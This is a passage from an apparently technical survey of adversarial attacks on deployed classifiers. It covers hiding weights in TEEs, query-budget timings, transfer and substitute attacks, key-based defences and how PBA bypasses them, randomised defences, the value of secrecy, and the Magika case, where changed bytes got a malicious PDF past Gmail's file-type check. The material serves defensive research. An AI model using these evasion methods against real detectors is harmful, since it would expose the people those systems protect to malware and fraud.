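Queyrut and colleagues say that Pelta offers no protection against black-box attacks, and that such attacks already assume the model's internal values are hidden. This is a large omission, because their attacker holds a copy of the model and can query it without limit. Pelta doesn't change the model's output for any picture, so a score-based attack such as Square Attack would succeed just as often with Pelta as without it.

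The 99.2% figure is therefore the accuracy against an attacker who keeps trying to use a gradient they can't compute, and it doesn't measure how safe the shielded model is against someone who holds a copy.

### Putting the whole model in the TEE

A developer could avoid the weaknesses of a split model by putting every layer in the TEE. According to Queyrut and colleagues, this wasn't feasible on TrustZone in 2023 for the older image classifier VGG-16 or anything larger.

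Smaller models might fit. NeuralHash has 1.8 million parameters, which take up about 7 MB as 32-bit numbers. Of the ten models that Zhou and colleagues used to test ModelObfuscator, nine had files smaller than 30 MB. Running them took more memory, between 3 and 237 MB, and only two stayed below 30 MB. The measured runs kept every intermediate result in memory, so a program that used memory more efficiently could probably fit several more.

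A fully protected model would also run more slowly, because it couldn't use the graphics processor outside the TEE that usually does most of the work in split designs. ShadowNet is meant to protect the weights without giving up that processor. As *TBNet* describes it, ShadowNet disguises the weights of its linear layers, sends the heavy calculations to the outside processor and recovers the true results inside the TEE. But the architecture remains visible, which would help an attacker who wanted to train a substitute.

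Queyrut and colleagues expect a call into the TEE to take a few milliseconds at most, which is acceptable for many applications. They didn't measure this delay for Pelta, because they simulated the TEE by withholding the hidden values from the attack.

Attackers can also break the hardware's protection. In 2017, Adrian Tang and colleagues used an attack called CLKSCREW to extract cryptographic keys from TrustZone by manipulating a phone's power management. The following year, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues read protected data from SGX, Intel's TEE, through a processor flaw they named Foreshadow, which Intel then patched. Weights in a TEE depend on the same protection as keys, though neither team was trying to steal a classifier. Zhou and colleagues note that attackers can also estimate a model's architecture from side channels such as running time and memory accesses, but consider it difficult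 to reconstruct the model exactly this way.

If the TEE is secure, the attacker can't see inside the copy but can still collect its labels or scores. A slow model would delay the attack. At one second per query, the score-based NES attack, which needs a median of 11,550 queries, would take just over three hours. The early label-only attack, which needs 2.7 million, would take about 31 days.

A TEE could also enforce limits that an ordinary file can't. The program inside it could return only a label, or count queries and answer only a set number per day. The owner couldn't remove these limits without breaking into the TEE, so the developer would regain some of the control it would have if it ran the classifier on its own server.

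The device's purpose determines how strict the limit can be. A camera that classifies 30 video frames per second has to answer about 2.6 million queries a day. At that rate, the score-based attack would take less than seven minutes and the label-only attack about 25 hours. A door camera that needs to classify only one picture a minute could limit queries to 1,440 a day, and the same attacks would then take eight days and five years. The more recent attacks that need fewer than 1,000 queries would still finish within a day.

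## When does an example made on the copy fool the deployed system?

An adversarial example made on a copy always fools the deployed system if the copy and the system are identical, including any preprocessing and built-in defence, and neither uses randomness.

Small differences between the copy and the target can make an example that barely fools the copy fail on the target. The three-feature classifier used earlier has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an offset of −0.5, and it gives the adversarial input (0.42, 0.48, 0.22) a score of −0.03, just on the "dog" side. Suppose this classifier is a copy with weights rounded to one decimal place, and the target's weights are (2.04, −0.96, 0.52). The target gives that input a score of 0.01 and still classifies it as "cat". The attacker can allow for this by perturbing the input slightly more. With ε = 0.2, the input becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.2), which scores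 −0.1 on the copy and −0.06 on the target.

Differences in precision seem to matter little in practice. Zhou and colleagues made adversarial examples on converted copies of phone classifiers, and at their larger budget nearly all of these examples also fooled the compressed originals.

Preprocessing can do more damage to an adversarial example. If the target halves a picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, a change of +8 to one pixel and −8 to the next cancels out. An attacker who knows about this step can add it to the copy and search for changes that survive it. Some examples survive much heavier distortion. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) mentions an experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues photographed an adversarial picture with a smartphone, and the photograph still fooled a model.

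### Why attacks transfer

If the defender has retrained the target, or the attacker has only a substitute trained on other data, the two models can differ in every weight. Attacks often transfer anyway. Demontis and colleagues explain this with the same first-order expansion that leads to FGSM. Let ĝ be the input gradient of the loss on the copy and g the input gradient on the target, both at the original picture. Under an ℓ₂ budget, the attacker's best step on the copy is ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖. On the target, it raises the loss by about

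Δℓ = ε · ‖g‖ · R, where R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when the copy and the target are the same model.

Suppose the input has two features, the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε = 0.1. An attacker who knows this gradient can raise the loss by 0.5. A copy with gradient (4, 3) has an alignment of 24/25 = 0.96, so its step raises the target's loss by 0.48. A copy with gradient (5, 0) has an alignment of 0.6 and raises it by 0.3. A copy with gradient (4, −3) has an alignment of 0, so its step has no effect. The length of the copy's gradient doesn't matter, since (8, 6) produces the same step as (4, 3). An attacker with an alignment of 0.6 can still raise the loss by 0.5 by making ε 1.67 times as large, as long as the loss stays close to linear.

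Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of the copy's gradient. The copy with gradient (4, 3) therefore works as well as the target itself, because its signs match those of the target's gradient, (3, 4). If the copy's gradient is (4, −3), the attacker raises the first feature and lowers the second. This changes the target's loss by 0.1 × (3 − 4) = −0.1, making the target slightly more confident in the right answer.

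The other term in the formula, ‖g‖, is the size of the target's input gradient. The larger it is, the more a given step can raise the loss, whichever copy the attacker used. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights during training, gave a model smaller input gradients and made it harder to fool. The comparison holds only between models of the same type, since one of their logistic classifiers had the largest gradients of any model but was not the most vulnerable.

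Demontis and colleagues also consider how much the substitute's loss depends on the particular data that went into it. They measure this as the variance of the loss at a given picture, across substitutes trained on different samples from the same source:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Suppose an attacker trains four substitutes, and an altered picture has losses of 1.9, 2, 2 and 2.1 on them, with a variance of 0.005. A second picture with losses of 0, 0.1, 3.9 and 4 has the same average but a variance of about 3.8, and it works only because of quirks in two of the substitutes. The target was trained on a different sample, so it may not share those quirks.

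To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and the substitute each learned from a separate set of 5,900 digits. The simpler, more strongly regularised substitutes had less variable losses and on average produced attacks that transferred better, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. Adversarial examples made on these substitutes also needed larger changes. The results were similar for an Android malware detector, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to each malicious program.

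The attacks used another model's gradients and transferred even to random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient of their own. One tree checked whether a single pixel's intensity exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change the tree's output.

The theory explains transfer better than it predicts it, because an attacker normally can't measure gradient alignment without the target's gradient. The tests also used tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 50 units for the digits. An attack computed on a smooth substitute can sometimes work better than one computed on the target itself, where the search may get stuck. Demontis and colleagues saw this with poisoning attacks and cite earlier work that found it with evasion attacks.

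### Training a substitute from labels

The best-known demonstration of a substitute attack used very little information. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only labels, doesn't know the target's architecture and has no large training set. The attacker starts with a small collection of pictures, for instance ten of each digit, and repeats three steps:

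1. Send every new picture to the target and record its label.
2. Train the substitute on all the labelled pictures so far.
3. For each picture x, create a new one, x + λ · sign(∇F(x)), where F is the substitute's output for the label the target gave and λ sets the size of the step.

The third step uses the substitute's input gradient to find the direction in which its output changes fastest, and makes a new picture by shifting each existing one in that direction. The target's labels for the new pictures show the attacker where the substitute's boundary is wrong. The collection doubles each round, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues had first tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful. The number, type and size of the substitute's layers made little difference to the attack.

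"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested the attack on classifiers that three companies had trained for the researchers and hosted online. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. Amazon's misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94% when the copy was a simple logistic regression model. These results are a decade old and come from models made for the researchers' own accounts, so they provide little evidence about the error rates of current services. The method also got past defences that hide the target's gradient.

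A later attack, described by Li, Guo and Chen in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), needs no contact with the target and at most 20 pictures from two classes. An ordinary classifier trained on so few pictures memorises them, so Li and colleagues trained a network to turn every picture of a class into one chosen picture of that class, its prototype. This forces the network to learn what separates the two classes. The attack then alters a picture so that the network's output moves away from the right prototype and towards a wrong one.

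This method used ten face pictures for each adversarial example and cut the accuracy of Clarifai's celebrity recognition service from 100% to 15.40%. Adversarial examples made with a professionally trained face recognition model did about as well. However, in their earlier tests on open-source face models, Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1, about three times the usual ε of 8/255.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum found in their survey that better data still helps. Someone with a slightly outdated copy probably has an advantage over all of these attackers, because the old and new versions usually share an architecture and most of their training data.

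### Giving the target a secret key

Transfer depends on the copy and the target having similar gradients, so a defender can try to make the gradients differ. In a key-based defence, the defender trains the classifier on pictures transformed using a secret key.

Suppose the key for the three-feature classifier reorders the features from (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₂, x₃, x₁). Training then gives weights of (−1, 0.5, 2), and the score of every input stays the same. An attacker who reads these weights but doesn't know about the reordering takes them as the gradient. To lower the score, they change each feature by ε, raising the first and lowering the other two. The real score rises by 2ε + ε − 0.5ε = 2.5ε, so the attack makes the classifier more confident in "cat".

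*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* applies this idea to pictures. It cuts each picture into small square blocks and transforms the contents of every block in the same way. One version shuffles the values within a block, a second inverts half of them, and a third encrypts half of them. The blocks stay in place, so the classifier can still recognise the layout. With blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, the encrypted version was 92.30% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 91.48% accurate under PGD with ε = 8. A network trained with a fast form of adversarial training was 46.44% accurate under the same attack.

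The attacker in these tests had the weights and knew the algorithm, but had to guess the key. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) counts n! possible keys for shuffling a block of n values. A 4 × 4 colour block has 48 values, which gives about 10⁶¹ orders. A 2 × 2 block has only 12 values and 479 million orders. At a millisecond per run, the attacker could try every order for the smaller block on a labelled picture in five and a half days, then use more pictures to test the orders that gave the right label.

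### Attacking without the key

The attacker doesn't need to guess the key if they can infer enough about it from the weights. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) replace the secret transformation with a trainable function h, keep the stolen classifier's weights fixed, and train h on ordinary labelled pictures until the classifier gets them right. In the small example, h would learn to put the features in the order that matches the weights (−1, 0.5, 2). The attacker then runs PGD through h and the classifier together. Rusu and colleagues call this parametric bypass approximation (PBA).

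PBA reduced the block-shuffling defence's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. The defence had looked strong against other attacks. For instance, it kept about 69% accuracy against attacks transferred from adversarially trained models under an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. The 2020 paper had argued that nobody could extract the key from the model. PBA lets an attacker use the key without learning it, because the classifier works only on pictures transformed the right way.

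Rusu and colleagues' own defence, LINAC, uses a more complicated transformation. For each picture, it trains a tiny network to predict the colour at each pixel. It then gives the classifier the values from one of that network's middle layers instead of the colours. A secret 64-bit key determines the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels. With the right key, the classifier was 93.08% accurate. With 100,000 random keys, its accuracy averaged around 30% and never exceeded 57%.

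The following table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 under attacks that don't use the key. A picture counts as correct only if it is still classified correctly under all four attack methods.

| Model on which the attacker made the examples | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| An ordinary classifier | 81.91% |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with other keys | 75.64% |
| A classifier adversarially trained for ℓ∞ changes | 54.97% |
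| Ten LINAC classifiers changed to give approximate colours | 51.17% |
| A classifier adversarially trained for ℓ₂ changes | 39.20% |
| All 23 of these models together | 37.04% |
| The stolen classifier with a learned stand-in (PBA) | 35.32% |

An evaluator who tried only the ordinary classifier would have reported more than double the robust accuracy. The ranking also fits Demontis and colleagues' finding about smooth substitutes, since adversarially trained models usually have smaller, steadier gradients. Rusu and colleagues didn't test that explanation, though.

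LINAC resisted attack much better than shuffling, but only because the learned stand-in matched it poorly. Together, the stand-in and the stolen weights were 95.35% accurate on unaltered pictures and 0% accurate under PGD, so the classifier itself has no robustness. Rusu and colleagues don't claim it does. Transforming one small picture with LINAC also takes as much computing as running a very large classifier on it.

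### Does the key stay secret?

All of these figures are for an attacker who has the weights but not the key. That can happen if the defender stores the two separately, and *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* advises keeping the key on the provider's server. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* suggests using the defence in self-driving cars, also with the key stored by the provider, but a car that classifies pictures without contacting a server must carry the key.

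In a readable copy, the key is a short number in the file or the program. Once the attacker has it, shuffling gives no protection, because backpropagation can pass through a reordering without approximation. LINAC's transformation would be harder to differentiate, but the attacker could run it and use the scores.

An attacker with a sealed copy can't read the key, but the copy still applies it to every picture, so the attacker can run a query-based attack on the complete system. The defence's reported results against query-based attacks don't cover this case, because the queries in those tests went through the attacker's own key and the scores came from a model that was receiving wrongly transformed pictures.

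A key can still limit the damage if each device has a different one. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya fine-tune a published vision transformer separately for each key, so an attacker who breaks into one phone gets a copy that differs from the classifier on every other phone. To test this, they fine-tuned a substitute with a guessed key and tried its adversarial examples on a model with another key, using ImageNet and ε = 4.

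| Fine-tuning method | Block size | Unaltered pictures | Examples from a model with another key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4 | 83.40% | 81.45% |
| All weights | 16 | 82.02% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.12% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.71% | 0.73% |

LoRA takes less compute than training all the weights because it leaves the original ones unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here less than 2% of the total. Models trained this way with different keys were so similar that attacks made on one worked almost as well on another. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the additional weights in the first layer don't fully capture the transformation.

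Full fine-tuning seems to keep examples made on one model from fooling another, but it took 15 hours on four high-end graphics processors. At that rate, giving each of a million phones its own key would take the same machine about 1,700 years. The test also used only one substitute model at a time, and Rusu and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker would do better by combining copies from several phones or adding adversarially trained models.

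*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) reduces the training needed by fine-tuning only a network's first and last layers. These layers and the key are secret, while the middle of the network is public. In the paper's ImageNet comparison, the earlier shuffling defence has 10.06% accuracy when the attacker trains a substitute with a guessed key, and the new defence has about 70%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 80.15% for the same network without a defence to 71.55% for a version with five sets of secret layers.

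That version chooses one of the five sets at random for each query. The attacker can prepare five sets with guessed keys and average the gradients over them. This succeeded on 14.77% of pictures under the ℓ∞ budget, up from 8.46% with a single set. MaungMaung and colleagues say that the defence needs further testing against adaptive attacks. The attacker in this test didn't have the secret layers, but someone with a readable copy would have them.

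### Random targets and repeated tries

Random choices make a single attempt less certain, but many attackers can try again. If an adversarial example fools a randomised target with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it works at least once in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1 and 20 tries, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

| Chance of success on each try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
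|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

An example that fools only one of the five secret versions has a 0.2 chance of success on each try, so it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 tries. The 14.77% success rate doesn't account for repeated tries.

An attacker can beat a randomised defence by resubmitting the same altered picture until the classifier mislabels it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The paper compares each randomised defence with a version that uses the same random values for every query. Suppose a randomised classifier labels each of 1,000 altered pictures correctly 90% of the time. With the random values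 fixed, it would label about 900 of them correctly, however often the attacker resubmitted them. With fresh values each time, it would label only about 122 correctly on all 20 of 20 tries. The attacker doesn't have to improve the pictures between tries and needs to see only whether the label has changed.

Lucas and colleagues measured this on randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy versions of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. Larger votes vary less from one query to the next, which weakens the effect, but even with 100 noisy copies per vote, the number the defence's inventors used, the randomised version became less robust than the fixed one as the number of tries grew.

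Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomness made these defences robust. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to PGD's success against randomised smoothing with five or more noisy copies of each picture, or against a defence that cleans pictures with an energy-based model. DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, fits their argument less well. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, though alternating between two patterns brought it back to 83%. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning. Part of the gap between fresh and fixed noise may also reflect a weak attack, since a gradient computed under one noise pattern can be wrong for the next.

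How much the attacker gains depends on what the target does after a failed attempt. An attacker can send the same message to a spam filter again and again, but if a phone locks after five failures, an example with a probability p = 0.1 of working on each try has only a 41% chance of unlocking it. The attacker can also use a copy to compare many candidate pictures offline and submit the one with the highest p.

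A defender could derive the noise from the picture itself, so that resubmitting the same picture always gets the same answer. But the attacker could get new noise by changing one pixel slightly. Using one fixed noise pattern for all pictures prevents this. If the copy contains the same pattern, the attacker can find an example offline that is certain to work, but if the target has its own pattern, that pattern acts as a secret key.

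## Does secrecy have any value as a defence?

Biggio and Roli contrast security by design, which assumes the attacker knows everything about the classifier, with security by obscurity, which hides information the attacker would otherwise learn by probing. They list four ways to hide it. The defender can collect training data at varying times and places, so that nobody else can easily gather a similar set. The defender can also use a classifier that is hard to reverse-engineer, such as an ensemble of several models, deny outsiders access to the classifier and its data, or add randomness to the output so that probing gives unreliable answers.

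Secret training data, ensembles and randomised outputs don't stop an attacker who has a readable copy of the classifier. The attacker doesn't need the training data once they have the weights, can run every model in the ensemble, and can average random outputs over as many runs as they like. The dispute over secrecy is therefore mostly about how much protection a secret gives before it leaks, and whether the defender can replace it afterwards.

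### The case against secrecy

A secret inside a product lasts only until one owner extracts and publishes it. If 10,000 people own a camera, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of extracting and publishing its weights, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Once the weights are published, the manufacturer can't make them secret again. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no such secret, and one who ships the model in an app may keep the weights secret only until somebody converts the file.

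Secrecy also makes a defence hard to assess. When testers lack information that a real attacker might obtain, their attacks may fail only for that reason. Pelta's 99.2% robust accuracy came from a test of this kind. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) calls reliance on obscurity risky at best, and at worst a source of false confidence. It objects to using obscurity as the main protection, but not as one measure among many.

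*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) argues that the reasons for distrusting secrecy come more from economics and human behaviour than from computer science. Software and hardware vendors have business reasons to keep vulnerabilities secret, since disclosure exposes their mistakes and may reveal intellectual property. The claim that secrecy protects customers is intuitive and suits these vendors, but they are under less pressure to fix flaws that nobody else can see.

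### The case for secrecy

Nobody has yet built a classifier that resists every adversarial example, so a defender may reasonably settle for making attacks slow and difficult. Secrecy can help because an attacker without a copy has to train substitutes or query the target, and the operator can limit and log those queries.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, add that most attackers look for an easier method. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. Their first case is the commercial phishing-page detector in NIST's account. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages (NIST gives 4,600), most of which simply looked unlike anything in the training data. Attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring on some of the others, all techniques known for decades.

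Their second case is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and combines machine learning with other methods. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The system's response is also delayed and depends on several layers. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" because an attacker may get no usable feedback and may not even know that a classifier was involved.

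The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. A real attacker may care more about the days spent thinking than about the extra 288 queries.

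Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worthwhile even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They say they can't prove the claim in their title, that real attackers don't compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could detect gradient use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It cites the earlier work for this and doesn't add a new search for incidents, so it shows only that the view persists.

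These cases support some kinds of secrecy better than others. Someone who crops or blurs a logo to get past a phishing detector doesn't use the gradient, so hiding it does nothing to stop them. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the optimisation takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark. The lack of quick, clear feedback seems to be what protected Facebook, and an attacker who obtains a copy of the classifier gets that feedback.

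### Hiding whether the model has a defence

The survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum found no attacks that used information about a defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) has since measured how much it helps an attacker to know only whether the target has a defence.

Fenaux and colleagues gathered 181 image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 92 undefended and 89 defended. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They used 18 models as substitutes and the other 163 as targets. They ran nine attacks on each substitute and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the targets. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and any wrong label from a target counted as a success.

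The table gives the targets' average error rate across the nine attacks. The figure in brackets is the increase, in percentage points, over the error rate on unaltered pictures.

| Substitute | Target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 77.4% (+71.4) | 57.4% (+33.2) |
| Defended | Undefended | 25.3% (+19.3) | 31.3% (+7.1) |
| Undefended | Defended | 14.8% (+2.5) | 30.0% (+1.7) |
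| Defended | Defended | 20.4% (+8.1) | 32.3% (+4.0) |

On average, attacks do better when the substitute and the target are both defended or both undefended. The difference is very large for an undefended target. It is smaller in absolute terms for a defended one, but on CIFAR-10 attacks that use a defended substitute still do about three times as much damage as those that use an undefended one. Two of the weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, were exceptions and did slightly better against defended ImageNet models when the substitute was undefended.

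The attacker's substitute model doesn't have to be as robust as the target. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a substitute. They found no consistent link between a substitute's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred. Hiding the strength of a defence therefore seems to gain little once the attacker knows that the target has one.

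These results also show that an evaluation can underestimate an attack when the simulated attacker knows too little. Earlier tests of transfer attacks used only undefended substitutes. The best attack raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points with undefended substitutes and by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much, with a defended one.

### Solving the game

Fenaux and colleagues compare two games to measure the value of hiding the defence. In both, the defender chooses a defended or an undefended target, and the attacker chooses a defended or an undefended substitute. The attacker tries to maximise the target's error rate, and the defender tries to minimise it.

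In the first version, the two sides choose simultaneously, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The second is a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker sees the defender's choice before responding. The difference between the two error rates is the accuracy the defender loses by disclosing the defence.

For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates are:

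| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose the defender uses the undefended model with probability q. The expected error rate is then

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q, if the substitute is undefended

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q, if the substitute is defended

The attacker will pick whichever substitute gives the higher error rate. The first expression rises with q and the second falls, so the defender does best where they are equal. That happens at q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.5%, where the error rate is 36.07%. By the same calculation, the attacker should use an undefended substitute 5.3% of the time.

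If the defender must reveal the choice, the error rate is 58.16% for an undefended target and 36.41% for a defended one. The defender therefore picks the defended model, and the error rate is 0.34 percentage points higher than it would be under secrecy, or about 17 more errors on the 5,000 test pictures.

The same attack produces a simpler game on CIFAR-10, because the defended target has the lower error rate against either substitute (15.68% versus 85.55%, and 29.47% versus 29.82%). The defender should therefore always use it. The attacker can work this out, so hiding the choice gives the defender no advantage.

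Across nine attacks and two datasets, openness hurt the defender in 11 of 18 games, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. Fenaux and colleagues also tested a more realistic game in which the attacker chooses the attack as well as the substitute. There, openness hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

### What the result is worth

The paper concludes that obscuring the defence is beneficial. Its results support only a weak version of this claim, because a benefit of a fraction of a point would rarely justify hiding how the defence works from customers and outside testers.

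In the VNI-FGSM example, the gain from secrecy comes from the undefended ImageNet models' higher accuracy on unaltered pictures, not from confusing the attacker's choice of substitute. Undefended models misclassify 24.22% of these pictures and defended models 28.34%, which is why the defender in the original game uses the undefended model about a fifth of the time. If the payoffs counted only the additional errors that the attack causes, the entries for a defended substitute would be 10.62 points for the undefended target and 8.07 for the defended one. The defended target would then be better against both substitutes, and secrecy would be worth nothing here either.

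In the Stackelberg game, an open defender can announce that it uses a defended model, but not that it chooses at random and uses an undefended one 21.5% of the time. When one side's gain is the other's loss, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a defender can publish the best set of probabilities without losing anything. An attacker who reads them still can't push the error rate above 36.07%, as long as the result of each random draw stays secret. The 0.34 points therefore measure the value of hiding the draw, so the policy can be public, much as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers.

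Secrecy helps a defender more when the attacker guesses wrong. An attacker who prepares VNI-FGSM examples on the assumption that an ImageNet target is undefended causes an error rate of 30.01% instead of 36.41% if the target is defended. On CIFAR-10, the same mistake lowers the error rate by 13.8 points. Researchers made this assumption in their benchmarks for years, so real attackers may make it too. But a defender can't count on that now that the better strategy has been published.

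The experiments cover only image classifiers, ℓ∞ changes at one budget per dataset, and attackers who can neither see the target's weights nor query it. Fenaux and colleagues exclude other attackers, arguing that companies usually guard their weights closely and can limit queries. Neither reason applies to someone who holds a copy. An attacker with a readable copy does not need to choose a substitute, and one with a sealed copy can find out whether it is defended by trying a few pictures. If they make ten VNI-FGSM examples on an undefended CIFAR-10 substitute, they can expect eight or nine to fool an undefended copy and one or two to fool a defended one.

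### Weights, method and key

People who argue about secrecy often mean different secrets. A defender may hide the weights, the method of defence, or a key that the method uses. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested all three on one deployed classifier.

Magika is a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Gmail uses it to send each attachment to the malware scanner for its type. Google had released Magika as open source, and Gmail ran it with the same weights, so anyone could download and inspect the model Gmail was using. Nasr and colleagues made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats by changing 13 bytes that don't affect how a file works. With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF through the service to their own account. They had to remove its ".pdf"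 extension first, because Gmail appears to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner.

The simplest remedy was to retrain the model and keep the new weights private. An attacker who prepared files on a single substitute model, trained with different random values, succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with 90% when they had the real weights. But as the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of an attack on the target itself. Retraining therefore restored some security after the old weights became public, but an attacker with enough money to train many substitutes could largely overcome it.

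Next, Nasr and colleagues kept secret which parts of a file the classifier reads. Magika normally reads the first 512 bytes, 512 from the middle and the last 512, but the private version read slightly different stretches. This made transfer much harder at first, though an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen stretches raised the success rate above 90%. An attacker who could send test files to the target needed fewer substitutes, because the target's answers narrowed down which bytes it was reading. Such a detail is hard to keep secret because it has a limited number of plausible values and an attacker can infer it from the system's behaviour.

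In their final defence, Nasr and colleagues put the input through one round of AES with a secret key and trained the private model on the result. AES is a standard cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes over several rounds. More rounds would hide the input better, but would scramble it too much for the model to learn to classify it accurately. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. Against this defence, an attacker with 512 substitutes, all trained with other keys, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since put the defence into Gmail.

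The researchers use the 50-byte budget to measure difficulty, but a real attacker can exceed it. A malicious file stays malicious however many harmless bytes the attacker changes, and many common formats have more than 1,000 freely editable bytes near the start. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their defence would fail against a direct attack by someone with the private weights and key, or against a large enough search using queries.

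Still, according to Nasr and colleagues, the public copy no longer gives an attacker any advantage under this arrangement, because it never contained the key. Secret weights alone could not achieve this. The next table shows what happens to each secret when a copy of the deployed system itself leaks.

| Secret | Readable copy leaks | Sealed copy leaks | To replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Lost | Unreadable, but the attacker can search with queries | Retrain; old adversarial examples may still transfer |
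| Defence method | Lost, or irrelevant because the attacker can attack the whole system | Test pictures may reveal it | Design and test another defence |
| Key stored in the copy | Lost | Unreadable, but the copy applies it to every input | Retrain with a new key |
| Key stored elsewhere | Safe, though the attacker may learn a stand-in for it from the weights | Safe, but the copy can't classify properly without it | Retrain with a new key |

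If an attacker gets a readable copy of the classifier, only a key stored elsewhere stays secret. This option is available mainly to services that classify on their own servers, as Gmail does.

### What disclosure gains

A developer who publishes a model or a defence gives attackers a head start, but also gives others a chance to find its faults. Outside researchers broke most of the ICLR 2018 defences, which shows how much this scrutiny matters.

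Deployed systems rarely get open scrutiny. Apruzzese and colleagues note that companies keep them closed, that researchers struggle even to reach the people who run them, and that an outsider who tests one can't see what happens inside. Academic work isn't fully open either. Only half of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 came with public code. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies pay rewards for reported flaws and publish outlines of how their systems fit together, neither of which requires releasing the weights.

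Magika looks like a success for openness. Its developers released it, warned that it was not robust and invited adversarial examples, and the resulting attack led to a better defence. But the case is weaker evidence of what outsiders would have found. Nasr and colleagues all worked at Google or Google DeepMind when they did the research, one of them had led the work on Magika, and they had test files from its developers and cooperation from Gmail. An outsider could have built the attack from the public weights, but testing it legally on Gmail or getting the new model deployed would have been harder.

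*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* describes openness as deciding what to disclose and to whom, which does not require developers to reveal every detail. Nasr and colleagues, for example, released the code for their defence, but the production key stays private. They did not publish the attack code, in case criminals used it, but universities can ask for access.
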